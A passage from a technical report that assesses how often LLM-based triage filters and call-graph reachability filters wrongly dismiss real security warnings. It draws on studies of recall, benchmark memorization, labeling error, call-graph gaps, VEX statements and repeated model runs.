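Part of the spread comes from a trade-off between removing false alarms and keeping real bugs. In the Java test, GPT-5 dismissed warnings much more readily than DeepSeek, so it removed more false alarms but also lost more vulnerabilities. The trade-off can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent lost 4% of the real bugs in one test and 22% in another, since it removed about the same share of false alarms in both.

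### The kind of bug

The 22% comes from the OWASP Benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities. Xiong and Zhang break these down by type. The filter dismissed 1.1% of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into a database query, and 2.4% of the flaws that let an attacker run system commands. But it dismissed 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws, in which a program uses an outdated method to produce a fingerprint of some data.

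The filter did nearly as badly on two other types. It dismissed 77% of the trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes untrusted data with trusted data, and half of the cookies that lacked a security setting. These four types make up about 27% of the real vulnerabilities in the test but about 92% of those the filter dismissed. It dismissed about 25 of the other 1,036, or 2.4%.

To recognize an injection flaw, the model has to trace text from the attacker to a dangerous command. With weak encryption, it also has to decide whether an outdated algorithm matters in this program. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the model may dismiss such warnings as advice about good practice, or assume protections that don't exist. Some security teams would agree that an outdated hash in a harmless place can wait, but the benchmark counts every such dismissal as a missed vulnerability.

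A team can use this pattern without improving the model. If ordinary code sent warnings of those four types straight to a person, the filter would have lost about 25 vulnerabilities instead of 314. People would have to review the false alarms of those types, but these make up only 297 of the benchmark's 1,325 harmless programs, or 22%. The filter could still remove most of the other false alarms.

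The good result on C and C++ code is also less impressive because of the kinds of warnings tested. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms were warnings that a variable was never used. A model can disprove such a warning by finding one place that uses the variable, which is far easier than showing that no input can cause an error. The sample also included warnings about dead code and suspicious comments, so some of the 28 real warnings may not have been about dangerous bugs. Keeping 27 of them is therefore weak evidence about how often the filter would dismiss a serious vulnerability.

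At Tencent, most methods did best on division by zero and worst on null pointers, where a program tries to use an object that isn't there. The study attributes the difference to the more varied code and more complicated conditions around null pointers. The sample had only 19 real division-by-zero bugs and 29 real null-pointer bugs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Style rules can be harder for a model than security rules. Deshapriya and colleagues tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model on warnings from two Java scanners, most of them about style and maintainability. On one set of 105 warnings about indentation, o4-mini was right 103 times. On 45 warnings from a rule that limits which objects a piece of code may call on, it was right 21 times.

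Misjudging a style warning seldom does much harm, but these results show why an average over many rules is a poor guide to any one rule. In one of the four sets, the open model was right on 60.7% of the warnings, while dismissing every warning would have been right on 61.5%. Deshapriya and colleagues also left out every rule that produced no false alarms in their sample. In the first set, this removed 392 of the 433 real warnings, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would dismiss warnings from the scanner's most reliable rules.

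### Test programs and company code

Many tests use synthetic programs, each written to contain one known flaw or a harmless imitation of it. The labels are reliable because whoever wrote the program knew whether it had the flaw, and researchers can easily test thousands of cases. But the programs tend to be short, and they contain little code unrelated to the warning.

One filter's results suggest that this can make a large difference. LLM4SA (Wen et al., 2024) gives a language model the warning along with code that program analysis links to it. Wen and colleagues report a recall of 94.6% over 9,547 warnings from open-source projects and Juliet, a synthetic test suite. In the Tencent study, LLM4SA's recall was between 65% and 86%, even though it ran on newer models.

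Apart from whether the code is synthetic, the two tests differ in the share of warnings that were real. According to Deshapriya and colleagues, it was about 84% for Juliet and 24% at Tencent, though this doesn't affect recall directly. Wen and colleagues also chose their instructions and examples for the kinds of bug they were testing, so some of the drop could come from using the filter on code and bugs it wasn't designed for, as a company that adopted it would.

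Code length seems to matter too. The functions containing the Tencent warnings that every method misjudged were on average 96 lines longer than those in the dataset as a whole, and had 21 more conditional statements. The models often overlooked a limit or lost track of a variable's value in such code. According to the study, its results may overstate how well the filters work, because Tencent's scanner mostly reports problems that involve only short stretches of code.

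Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed a larger share of real warnings on the synthetic OWASP Benchmark than on actual C and C++ projects, because the benchmark contains many flaws of the types the model handles badly. Results on synthetic code can therefore understate or overstate how well a model performs on real projects, and a team can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

Tests on real projects may include few or no real bugs. Deshapriya and colleagues describe a test of LLM4FPM, a filter from 2024, in which two experts examined 50 warnings from open-source projects. The experts confirmed 43 as false alarms and couldn't decide about the other seven. The filter removed 37 of the 43, but with no confirmed bugs in the sample, the test couldn't measure how many real bugs the filter would dismiss.

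Larger field trials can have the same gap. Chen and colleagues ran VulnSAGE on 45,440 warnings from the 200 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub. They triggered 104 defects in running programs. The projects' maintainers had replied about 26 of these and confirmed 24. This is good evidence that VulnSAGE finds real bugs among a large number of warnings, but it doesn't show how many real bugs VulnSAGE dismissed.

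### Tests that the model has already seen

Language models learn from public text and code, which may include the benchmarks researchers use to test them. A model might then repeat an answer from its training data, so it would score higher on the benchmark than on a company's private code.

The Juliet suite is especially vulnerable to leaked answers, because it has been public for years and its programs use names containing "good" and "bad". Klieber and colleagues removed such clues, but o4-mini could often still identify the original test case, so hiding the names isn't enough to make the test new to the model.

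A model that recognizes a program may still work out the verdict rather than recall it. In a second experiment, with flipped verdicts, Klieber and colleagues found signs that o4-mini was reasoning about the Juliet programs rather than reciting memorized answers. They say the model may still be overfitted, meaning unusually good at this particular suite.

They therefore based their general claims mainly on a different suite, FormAI, and scored the models against their own unpublished labels. No model could have memorized those labels, and recall was still at least 98%. This is the best evidence in the table that a language model can achieve both high recall and a high removal rate. But a language model generated the FormAI programs, so they may be easier for another model to analyze than company code that many people have changed over many years.

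Xiong and Zhang tested for memorization differently, by giving each model only the name of an OWASP test file and asking whether the program was vulnerable. The three models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, no better than always answering "vulnerable", since 51.6% of the programs are. This shows that the models had not learned to connect file names with answers. It doesn't show whether they would recognize the code, as o4-mini often could with Juliet.

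The C and C++ test better guards against the model having seen the answers in training. Developers fixed the bugs in its projects 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, and the researchers labeled the warnings themselves. The model may have seen older versions of the projects, but not these fixes or labels.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that researchers have found that smaller models built specially for sorting warnings benefited from data leakage, meaning that information about the test answers had slipped into the training data.

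Deshapriya and colleagues argue that language models do much worse on data they haven't seen. Their best F1 scores for identifying false alarms ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 on four newly labeled sets, while earlier studies had reported nearly perfect scores on public benchmarks. The labels were new, but the models had probably seen much of the code, which came from Stack Overflow and the open-source web server Apache Tomcat. The warnings also concerned different rules than in the earlier studies, so memorization may explain only part of the gap.

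### What the model gets to read

A warning points to one line, but the information needed to judge it may be elsewhere. Chen and colleagues give an example from the web server nginx, where the analyzer Infer warned that the program might copy too much text into a 2,048-byte buffer. The text always fits because it comes from a fixed table whose longest entry is six bytes, but a model can't determine this from the reported line alone.

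VulnSAGE therefore collects the code that determines the relevant values before the model starts reasoning. Without this step, its accuracy fell by 15 to 27 percentage points, depending on the test set. The model must then list the program relations its conclusion depends on, and conventional analysis checks that they exist. For example, if the conclusion depends on a helper function having already set up an object, the analysis checks that the program passed that object to the helper and not a similar one.

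On one of the four test sets, turning off this check raised the number of real bugs the filter dismissed from one to three. On another, it raised the number of false alarms the filter called real from 4 to 14. A difference of two bugs could be chance, but the check catches cases where the model applies a true statement about one object to another, a mistake that makes a wrong dismissal convincing.

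Missing context doesn't have to cause wrong dismissals if the filter can abstain. When Xiong and Zhang prevented Claude Sonnet 4 from opening other files in the C and C++ test, it gave no verdict on 26 warnings that it had previously judged correctly, but it wrongly dismissed none.

The instructions can affect recall more than the context does. In the same test, Xiong and Zhang gave Claude the scanner's report and the whole flagged file, with a plain request for a verdict. Claude dismissed 1 of the 28 real warnings and 8 of the 22 false alarms. With LLM4SA's instructions and nearly the same material, it dismissed 9 real warnings and 17 false alarms. A published recall figure therefore applies to a particular model and set of instructions, and a team that rewrites the prompt needs to measure recall again.

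A model can also achieve high recall by being suspicious of everything. On the OWASP Benchmark, running DeepSeek Chat in SWE-agent turned 145 of its correct dismissals into vulnerability reports. Its explanations often cited problems other than the one in the original warning, such as an error message that revealed too much or a missing cookie setting. Xiong and Zhang call this shift from checking one warning to looking for anything wrong "scope drift".

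This may partly explain why DeepSeek dismissed no vulnerabilities in the Java test, where it also ran in a framework that let it explore. A warning kept for a bad reason still reaches the reviewer, so it rightly counts toward recall. But the model's explanation could direct the reviewer to the wrong problem, and if someone fixed that unrelated fault, the filter might start dismissing the vulnerability.

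### Who decided which bugs were real

To count a filter's mistakes on real code, somebody has to label each warning first, and that person can be wrong. In Xiong and Zhang's Java test, two of the 50 labels came from matching warnings with known fixes. One researcher assigned the other 48, consulting experts when unsure. In the C and C++ test, two people labeled all 50 warnings separately and disagreed about seven before settling on an answer. The filter's miss rate in that test depends on a single lost warning, so changing even a few labels could alter it considerably.

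Tencent's labels had more checks, because a second reviewer examined every warning that the first had called false. The company also marked hard cases as unresolved, and the researchers left those out of the dataset, along with warnings whose surrounding code was unavailable. Excluding these warnings made the labels more reliable but probably made the test easier, since a filter in daily use would have to deal with them too.

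The labels in OpenVuln come from comparing each warning with known fixes, as Deshapriya and colleagues point out. If the code also contains a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, a warning about it counts as a false alarm, and a filter that dismisses the warning is scored as correct.

Such errors make a filter look safest when it misses the same bugs as the reviewers. In the manual review of Linux driver warnings described earlier, reviewers dismissed four of 24 real bugs. Suppose a language model dismissed the same four and kept the other 20. Its recall would be 100% when measured against the reviewers' labels, although its true recall would be 83%. This overlap is plausible because a safety check that looks complete can mislead both a person and a model.

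In a few cases, an explanation from o4-mini or another model convinced Klieber and colleagues that they had labeled a warning incorrectly. Correcting those labels was reasonable, since the aim is to find out which bugs are real. But if researchers recheck only the warnings where the model's answer differs from theirs, they will never find the bugs that both missed, and the corrections can only raise the model's score. To avoid this, they could also recheck a random sample of the warnings where the answers matched, preferably before reading the model's explanations.

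Running the program can show whether some reported flaws are real without relying on anyone's judgment. Klieber and colleagues had a language model write small programs meant to trigger the reported flaw, and a separate check tested whether each trigger was valid. The check rejected every trigger aimed at a false alarm, so a trigger that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. Passing triggers could therefore expose real bugs that reviewers had labeled as false alarms. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a report is a false alarm, because the model may not have found the right input.

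### Small samples and newer models

Even with perfect labels, most of these tests contain too few real bugs to measure the miss rate precisely. The filter that missed one of 28 real warnings has a measured miss rate of 3.6%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 18%. The interval is about 2% to 12% for VulnSAGE, which missed five of 90, and about 7% to 20% for LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4, which missed 13 of 105.

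The intervals for VulnSAGE and LLM4PFA overlap, and the two filters worked on different code, so the table can't show which is better. DeepSeek kept all 19 real vulnerabilities in the Java test, but a filter that loses 15% on average would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 is much too large to be chance, since GPT-5 lost 12 of 18 on the same set of warnings.

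These intervals account only for chance, not for unfamiliar code, different kinds of bug or wrong labels, which may matter more when a company uses the filter on its own software.

All the models named in the table except LineVul, which is older, came out in 2024 or 2025, and today's best models are considerably more capable. They should be better at telling real bugs from false alarms, but that doesn't guarantee higher recall, because a more capable model can also dismiss more warnings. GPT-5, the newest model in Xiong and Zhang's Java test, missed between 47% and 67% of the real vulnerabilities, depending on the setup, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed between 11% and 26%. When it made the final decision in the Android test described earlier, the newer GPT-5.5 also missed more than a quarter of the bugs.

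A team checking whether a newer model is good enough will need a fairly large test. If a filter's true recall is 95%, the test needs about 200 real bugs to have a four-in-five chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%. In the table, only the synthetic OWASP Benchmark has that many.

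## How often a "not reachable" verdict is wrong

The filters in those tests decide whether flagged code is flawed. A reachability filter checks only whether the program can run that code, and companies use it mostly for vulnerabilities in libraries. It searches the program's call graph and can follow only the calls recorded there, although a verdict from such a search looks more reliable than a language model's opinion.

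### From vulnerable function to dismissal

A reachability filter first identifies the vulnerable function, usually from the public advisory. It then builds a call graph of the product and picks the entry points, where execution can start, such as a program's main function. It follows every call from those points and lists the functions it reaches. If the vulnerable function isn't on the list, the filter dismisses the alert.

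Suppose a program's `main` function calls `start`, `start` calls `upload`, `upload` calls `read_reply`, and `read_reply` calls `unpack`, a library function with a known vulnerability. `start` calls `upload` through a variable that holds whichever function the user's command selects. An analyzer that can't work out the variable's value leaves this call out of the graph. The search then stops at `start`, and the filter concludes that the program can't reach `upload`, `read_reply` or `unpack`.

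This graph contains three of the four calls, or 75%, but only two of the five functions are reachable in it. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) measures recall separately for the targets of each call and for the functions reachable from the entry points. A filter depends on the second figure, which can be much lower. If a graph contained 90% of a program's calls and the missing ones were random, a chain of four calls would be complete only 66% of the time. A second route to the same function would make the graph more likely to show it as reachable.

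### Why reachability filters are attractive

Dependency scanners compare the versions of a product's libraries with a database of known vulnerabilities, without checking whether the product uses the flawed part. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) examined 113 alerts that two popular scanners raised about 16 open-source projects. They confirmed nine, and the other 92% were false alarms. In one Ruby project, the scanners raised ten alerts about a large library called ActiveSupport. Almost all concerned attacks over HTTP, and the project never loaded the vulnerable modules.

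When the researchers checked whether each project used the vulnerable functions, the 113 alerts fell to 42, including all nine real ones. This removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or 68%. (The paper gives 61.9%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Keeping nine out of nine is weak evidence of high recall, because the labels and the filter relied on much the same check. Where an advisory named the vulnerable functions, the researchers labeled the alert real or false by searching the code for uses of them. If the search missed a use, the label and the filter could both be wrong in the same way. The researchers also note that their analysis doesn't cover reflection or code that a program loads while running.

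Zhou and colleagues automated the check for 12 Go projects and cut 121 alerts to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a form that software can read. Most advisories for other languages mention them only in prose, if at all, so a person often has to do even the first step of the filter.

Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026), in *CAPE*, applied a static search to 6,138 alerts about 30 open-source applications and found 43.3% of the vulnerabilities unreachable. They describe these as vulnerabilities that no execution of the application can trigger, but their evidence is that about 2,660 searches found no path.

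### Checking the verdicts by running the program

Running a program can prove some "not reachable" verdicts wrong, because any function that runs is reachable, whatever the call graph contains. It can't confirm the remaining verdicts, since a function that didn't run might run with different input. Counting the "unreachable" functions that run therefore gives a minimum number of wrong verdicts.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, made this check on two Python programs: asciinema, which records and replays terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. Their filter, SourceLens, takes its call graph from an open-source code analyzer called Joern. SourceLens starts from functions named main and from the code that runs when Python loads each file.

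In asciinema, the search reached 11 of 134 functions. The project's own integration script ran 86 of the other 123, and the researchers' additional runs, such as uploads to a local server and deliberate errors, raised that total to 113. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions judged not reachable ran, even though the program had no network access and so never handled a successful search.

The shares of dismissals that were wrong, 92% for asciinema and 79% for Sublist3r, are similar, but the filter's recall was very different. Of the functions that ran, it had found 11 of 124 reachable in asciinema (9%) and 51 of 70 in Sublist3r (73%).

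Semgrep raised six security warnings about the two programs, and SourceLens classified the code behind five of them as unreachable. Those five verdicts were wrong, because the warnings were all in asciinema functions that ran, two of them under the project's own script. One warning concerned possible command injection in the function that records the terminal, which is the program's main job. The study doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit the code behind any of the five warnings.

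A smaller test used 20 known vulnerabilities in Python packages. The researchers treated every public function as an entry point because other programs call a package's functions. In 13 cases, the vulnerable code was itself an entry point. SourceLens wrongly judged two of the other seven to be unreachable. One was in oauthenticator, where the vulnerable class has only private methods, which a separate framework calls when a program reads a setting that nobody has set.

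### A few calls that decide everything

Much of the problem in asciinema has the same cause as in the five-function example. When the user types a command, such as one to record or play, the program stores the matching class and runs it later. Joern's graph is missing the resulting calls. Restoring three of them made 27 of the executed functions reachable. A fourth missing call goes through a parameter whose default value is the recording function, and restoring it added 23 more. These four calls account for 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. Reaching all 113 functions took 50 calls, most of which added only one function each. In Sublist3r, one missing call from the main function to a search-engine class accounts for 11 of the 19 wrong verdicts.

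Other missing calls don't look like calls in the source code. Python runs certain methods automatically when a program opens a "with" block, which sets something up and cleans up afterwards, or reads a property whose value a method computes. In asciinema, restoring the calls that go through stored values left 46 of the 113 functions unreachable, and restoring the automatic calls as well reduced that to 12.

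People overlook such calls too, or don't count them. Researchers had built call graphs for the programs by hand, spending about ten hours on each project. In asciinema, 66 functions were unreachable according to both the hand-built graph and Joern, but 57 of them ran. A study that used the hand-built graph as its answer key would have scored all 57 wrong verdicts as correct. Some of the gaps may be a matter of definition, since the researchers may not have counted reading a property as a call.

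### Answering "unknown" instead

SourceLens can also return "unknown" instead of "not reachable", and it never hides a warning that has an "unknown" verdict. A rule changes the verdict to "unknown" when something about the function suggests that the graph is incomplete around it. For example, the function's name may begin with an underscore, which in Python marks private methods and those that Python calls automatically, or the graph may contain no calls to or from the function.

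The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five on security warnings. It relied heavily on names, and without them it would have changed 14 verdicts in asciinema and none in Sublist3r. The functions behind asciinema's commands have ordinary names, and the graph around them looks complete because the missing call is several steps higher up. A rule that examines only the function and its file can't detect that the call is missing.

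The study can't show whether the rule separates wrong verdicts from right ones. In the two programs, only 15 of the functions judged "not reachable" never ran, and the rule changed five of those to "unknown" as well. When all of a package's public functions are entry points, only functions with an underscore in their names can be unreachable. In one test of this kind, the rule changed all 5,322 "not reachable" verdicts, which left the filter with nothing to dismiss.

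### Two programs that looked wrong from the start

The rates of 92% and 79% don't generalize to other Python programs because of how the researchers chose the two they studied. Of the benchmark's five projects with hand-built call graphs, they chose the two in which the hand-built graph and Joern's disagreed in a usable way. They excluded one project because the two graphs agreed on every negative verdict, another because the hand-built graph reached almost no code, and a third because its entry script was missing. They settled on these criteria after seeing the first results of an earlier analysis.

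"Not reachable" verdicts may not be much safer to trust in the project where the graphs agreed. All 23 matched the hand-built graph, but 57 wrong verdicts in asciinema also matched the hand-built graph there. Nobody ran the project with the 23 verdicts for the study, because its scripts need trained models and datasets.

The rate for any program also depends on where its first missing call is, since the same gap near the end of a chain would have cut off one function instead of dozens. The result seems robust to small changes in the tool. The latest Joern release gave the same negative verdicts, and following references to functions as well as calls made only 10 of asciinema's 123 functions reachable and none of Sublist3r's 24.

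Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski review earlier studies that found lower rates, but these are still far too high to treat "not reachable" as proof. A tool for JavaScript packages missed 47.6% of the cases that a manual check found reachable. Eclipse Steady combines static analysis with test runs. In one study, 7.9% of the cases with reachable vulnerable code were found only by combining the two methods, and in a later study 11.7% were.

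### Call graphs for Java, Android and Python

Two studies measured how common the underlying gaps are in larger collections of programs by comparing static call graphs with the calls made when the programs ran. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) ran Java programs with existing and generated tests. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) used the test suites of 39 Python projects.

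Two studies cover Android. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) fed random input to apps for five minutes each and compared the methods that ran with the call graphs from 13 tools. In *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, Islam and Guan (2026) looked at five tools and counted only methods on a published list of those that obtain or could disclose sensitive data.

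| Study | Programs | What it counted | Share found in the static graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* | Java | Recall for the median program | 88% |
| Samhi and colleagues | Android | Methods that ran, average of 13 tools | 39% |
| Islam and Guan | Android | Security-sensitive methods, median app | 41% to 96%, depending on the tool |
| Bouzenia and colleagues | Python | Calls that happened | 49% |
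| Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski | asciinema | Functions that ran | 9% |
| Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski | Sublist3r | Functions that ran | 73% |

The 49% for Python overstates the problem for a vulnerability filter. About 59% of the called functions missing from the static graphs are methods of Python's built-in types, such as the method that strips spaces from text. Another 12% or so only appear to be missing because the two tools name the same function differently. That leaves roughly 15% of all called functions missing for other reasons, which is still a lot if one gap can hide dozens of functions.

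Android apps are harder to analyze because the operating system calls much of their code. For example, when an app asks Android to run a background task, Android calls the app's doInBackground method, which the app itself never calls. An analyzer without a rule for this feature treats that method, and any code called only from it, as unreachable. Every tool tested missed at least 35% of the methods that ran without a call from inside the app, according to slides by Samhi and colleagues.

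Attackers already exploit paths that analysis tools miss. The Scylla malware starts its harmful code through Android's job scheduler, and only 4 of the 13 tools found a path to the trigger.

The choice of algorithm, like a threshold, also trades false alarms against missed dangers. FlowDroid, a widely used Android analyzer, can build its call graph by assuming that a call may go to any method the declared types allow. On the 126 apps that every tool could process, this graph contained 38% of all methods and missed an average of 1,294 methods that ran. With a more precise algorithm, the graph contained 5% and missed 1,965. A filter that used the more precise algorithm would dismiss far more alerts and wrongly treat more live code as unreachable.

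However, a team can't rely on a single published figure for a tool's recall. Islam and Guan found that a tool called Gator covered 95.6% of security-sensitive methods in the median app, but in the earlier study it missed more of the executed methods than almost any other tool. The studies used different apps, configurations and lists of methods. Gator also produced no graph for 31% of Islam and Guan's apps, and a filter that treated a missing graph as "no path found" would dismiss everything in those apps.

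### Where a language model can help

A language model could suggest calls that the analyzer left out. In the five-function example, it might read the code that fills the variable and add the call from `start` to `upload`. A wrong suggestion would do little harm, because an extra call can only make more functions reachable and so give the reviewer a false alarm. Letting a model delete calls it classifies as impossible is more dangerous, because one wrong deletion can hide a real vulnerability.

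Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, use language models to find out why Java analyzers miss calls. Their system, CGRizz, runs programs and collects calls that are missing from the static call graph. For each one, a model proposes which pattern in the program caused the miss and which part of the analyzer failed to handle it. CGRizz accepts the explanation only if a monitor detects the pattern while the program runs, a small test program reproduces the missing call, and a warning inserted into the analyzer fires at the suspected place. A manual audit confirmed all 151 accepted explanations.

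The modified analyzer can then warn about new programs without running them. In tests on programs that CGRizz hadn't learned from, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness. This is more promising than SourceLens's rule because the warning appears at the gap, however far that is from the vulnerable function. But a warning that a call has an unknown target doesn't show which code the call can reach. A cautious filter might have to suspend a large share of its dismissals because of one warning, and some gaps would still produce no warning.

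A team could also ask a model whether the product can reach the vulnerable function. If the answer is yes, the model can give a path for someone to check, but a no has the same weakness as any other dismissal that rests on a model's explanation. The model could be right more often than the analyzer, because it may account for framework conventions that the analyzer misses. Using the model to overturn "not reachable" verdicts would be safer than using it to issue them.

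### Code that proves a call can run

The strongest evidence a model can provide that a library call is reachable is a program that makes the call. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates such programs for Java. The system finds the places where a project calls a library and searches the call graph for a path to each from a public method. It then runs the project's own tests. For each call the tests don't reach, a language model gets the code along the path and writes a short program meant to trigger the call.

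FIKA compiles and runs the program, then checks whether it executed the line with the library call. It rejects programs that override the project's methods or extend its classes, because the model sometimes replaced part of the code it was supposed to run. After a failure, FIKA gives the model the error messages and has it try again, up to five times.

In eight projects, existing tests reached 1,754 of 3,219 library calls, and FIKA reached 609 of the remaining 1,465. FIKA also reached 43 of 44 library calls linked to known vulnerabilities, while a conventional tool that generates test inputs reached 36 in the same time.

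This is good evidence for keeping those 43 alerts, and perhaps for reading them first, but it's no reason to dismiss the others. FIKA failed to reach 856 library calls, often because the model couldn't set up the objects or settings the code needs. It failed to reach the vulnerability for the same reason. An attacker or an ordinary user might easily create those conditions.

FIKA's test also leaves negative verdicts unchecked. Semgrep had reported 177 vulnerabilities across the tested modules, and FIKA's static search found paths to 58. Existing tests already reached 14 of these, which left the 44 in the test. FIKA wrote no programs for the other 119, so the experiment wouldn't have revealed any that were reachable through a call the static search missed.

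A team could run a similar system on its dismissed alerts, and each success would show that a verdict was wrong. The model's task would be harder, because there is no path in the graph to give it. When Gamage and colleagues withheld the path, the model reached 221 library calls, compared with 384 on the first attempt with full information.

FIKA counts any public method as an entry point, so even a successful program may call a method that the finished product never uses. Success also shows only that the vulnerable code can run, not that an attacker can control what happens there.

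### When a supplier passes the verdict on

A software vendor may send its reachability verdicts to customers in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX statement gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability. If the vendor concludes that its product can't reach the vulnerable code, it can declare the product "not affected", and a customer's scanner can then hide the alert.

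Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX communicates a verdict but doesn't verify it. If a call is missing from the supplier's call graph, its customers get the wrong answer too, and those without the source code are unlikely to notice. A verdict that is right for the supplier can also be wrong for a customer who adds a plug-in or turns on a feature that calls the vulnerable function. Podder and colleagues note that suppliers' statements don't account for how each customer deploys the product. They also report that fewer than 5% of advisories come with a VEX statement, so the damage from wrong ones is probably limited for now.

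VEX has an "under investigation" status, which suits an "unknown" verdict much better than "not affected" does. A supplier could also name its analyzer and entry points in the statement, so that customers with an unusual setup know to check for themselves.

A supplier has reason to check much more carefully than any one customer would, because one correct review protects all its customers. Under the cost rule, a team should review an alert if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the review. If a wrong "not affected" would cause the same loss to each of 500 customers, and one customer could justify a $20 review, the supplier could justify spending up to $10,000. That would pay for running the product and trying to reach the vulnerable code.

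## Whether a language model's wrong dismissals are random

A language model can give opposite verdicts on the same alert from one run to the next, whereas a call-graph search gives the same answer every time. If the model's wrong dismissals are random, a team can remove most of them by running the filter several times and keeping any alert on which the runs disagree. In that case, the team can also check a sample of past dismissals and expect a similar miss rate next month.

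If the model dismisses a danger because it misunderstands something, it will probably dismiss it again on the next run. A random sample of past alerts still gives the right average rate of wrong dismissals, unless the people checking it share the misunderstanding, as reviewers did with the Android audio-driver bug. But the rate can be much higher on a new project that has more of the alerts the model misunderstands, or when an attacker has worked out which alerts those are.

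### Three runs of the same filter

Suppose a filter misses 10% of real dangers in a single run, and a team dismisses an alert only if three runs all dismiss it. If the runs' mistakes are independent, the team misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the dangers. If the same misunderstanding causes the mistake every time, the team still misses 10%.

Both filters have a recall of 90%, so a single-run test can't distinguish them. Most real filters are probably somewhere in between. If a model always dismisses 5% of dangers and dismisses each of the others about 5.3% of the time, a single run misses 10% of dangers. Dismissing a case only when three runs all agree reduces that to about 5%, and more runs would hardly reduce it further.

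Requiring runs to agree on a dismissal also leaves more false alarms in the queue. The filter in the thousand-alert example kept 57 of 950 false alarms. If its verdicts on false alarms were independent from run to run, all three runs would dismiss only 83% of them, leaving 161. Reading the extra 104 is worthwhile if the added runs catch all five dangers that the filter missed, but they will catch none of them if those mistakes are systematic.

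A majority vote keeps fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. The table shows how likely each rule is to miss a danger if the runs are independent.

| Chance that one run dismisses the danger | Majority of three runs dismisses it | All three runs dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 6.4% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a model dismisses a particular danger in more than half of its runs, a majority vote is more likely to miss it than a single run would be. Klieber and colleagues used repeated runs in the tests where recall was at least 98%, but repetition helped BugLens much less. In the Android test by Li and colleagues, BugLens with GPT-5.5 still missed 14 bugs after a majority vote of three runs, so at least two runs must have dismissed each bug.

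In Xiong and Zhang's test on the OWASP Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 22% of 1,411 real vulnerabilities. If every vulnerability had that same chance of dismissal, a filter that dismissed only what three independent runs all dismissed would miss about 16. But the miss rate ranged from zero to 85%, depending on the type of flaw. If each vulnerability had the miss rate of its own type, the same filter would miss about 179, or 13%, even with independent runs. It would miss more if some vulnerabilities were harder for the model to detect than others of the same type.

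### How much repeated runs differ

In most studies of repeated runs, models search for flaws rather than judge alerts, and their results vary a great deal. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. The scans reported 243 different places in the code, but only 56 appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave fully consistent results over three identical trials, though Gemini came close.

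Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran each of 24 combinations of model and software framework twice on a company's production code. A combination's two runs shared between 35% and 83% of the confirmed security flaws that either run found. Many of the misses were therefore random enough that a second run could catch them.

A model searching code for flaws can miss one because it never examines the right part of the code, and the parts it examines may change from run to run. A triage filter starts from an alert that already identifies the suspect line. It can still fail to check relevant information elsewhere, but studies of models searching for flaws probably make triage mistakes look more random than they are.

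Some misses recur even in searches. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran Claude models five times on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with 44 flaws reported by Snyk's own scanner. At a medium effort setting, Claude Opus 4.6 found the same 25 flaws in every run, and the four extra runs found no more of the 44. At a high setting, it missed every path-traversal flaw in the largest project all five times. These flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The list of 44 isn't independent, because Snyk sells the scanner that produced it, but this matters less for measuring whether a model repeats its misses.

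Across all five configurations, 134 of the 158 matches with Snyk's list recurred in every run, but half of the reports that matched nothing on the list appeared only once. If triage works the same way, runs would disagree more often about false alarms than about real dangers.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

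A second run can also introduce mistakes, depending on what the team does with a disagreement. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own reports in a separate session and discard those it now classified as false. A later review of 1,232 of the discarded reports classified 680 as real, though many of these duplicated reports that the model had kept. Counting each fault once per run, the models kept 3,979 real faults and lost 455, a recall of about 90%. The recheck discarded a report after a single vote against it. A rule that kept any report with at least one vote in its favor would have lost none of the 455, but it would also have removed no false alarms.

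### Asking a different model

A team could use models from different companies instead, in the hope that different training leads to different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to triage, if the models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of real dangers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

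p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model misses 10% of dangers, another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both models will miss 0.5% of dangers. That share could be as high as 5% if the first model also misses every danger the second one misses.

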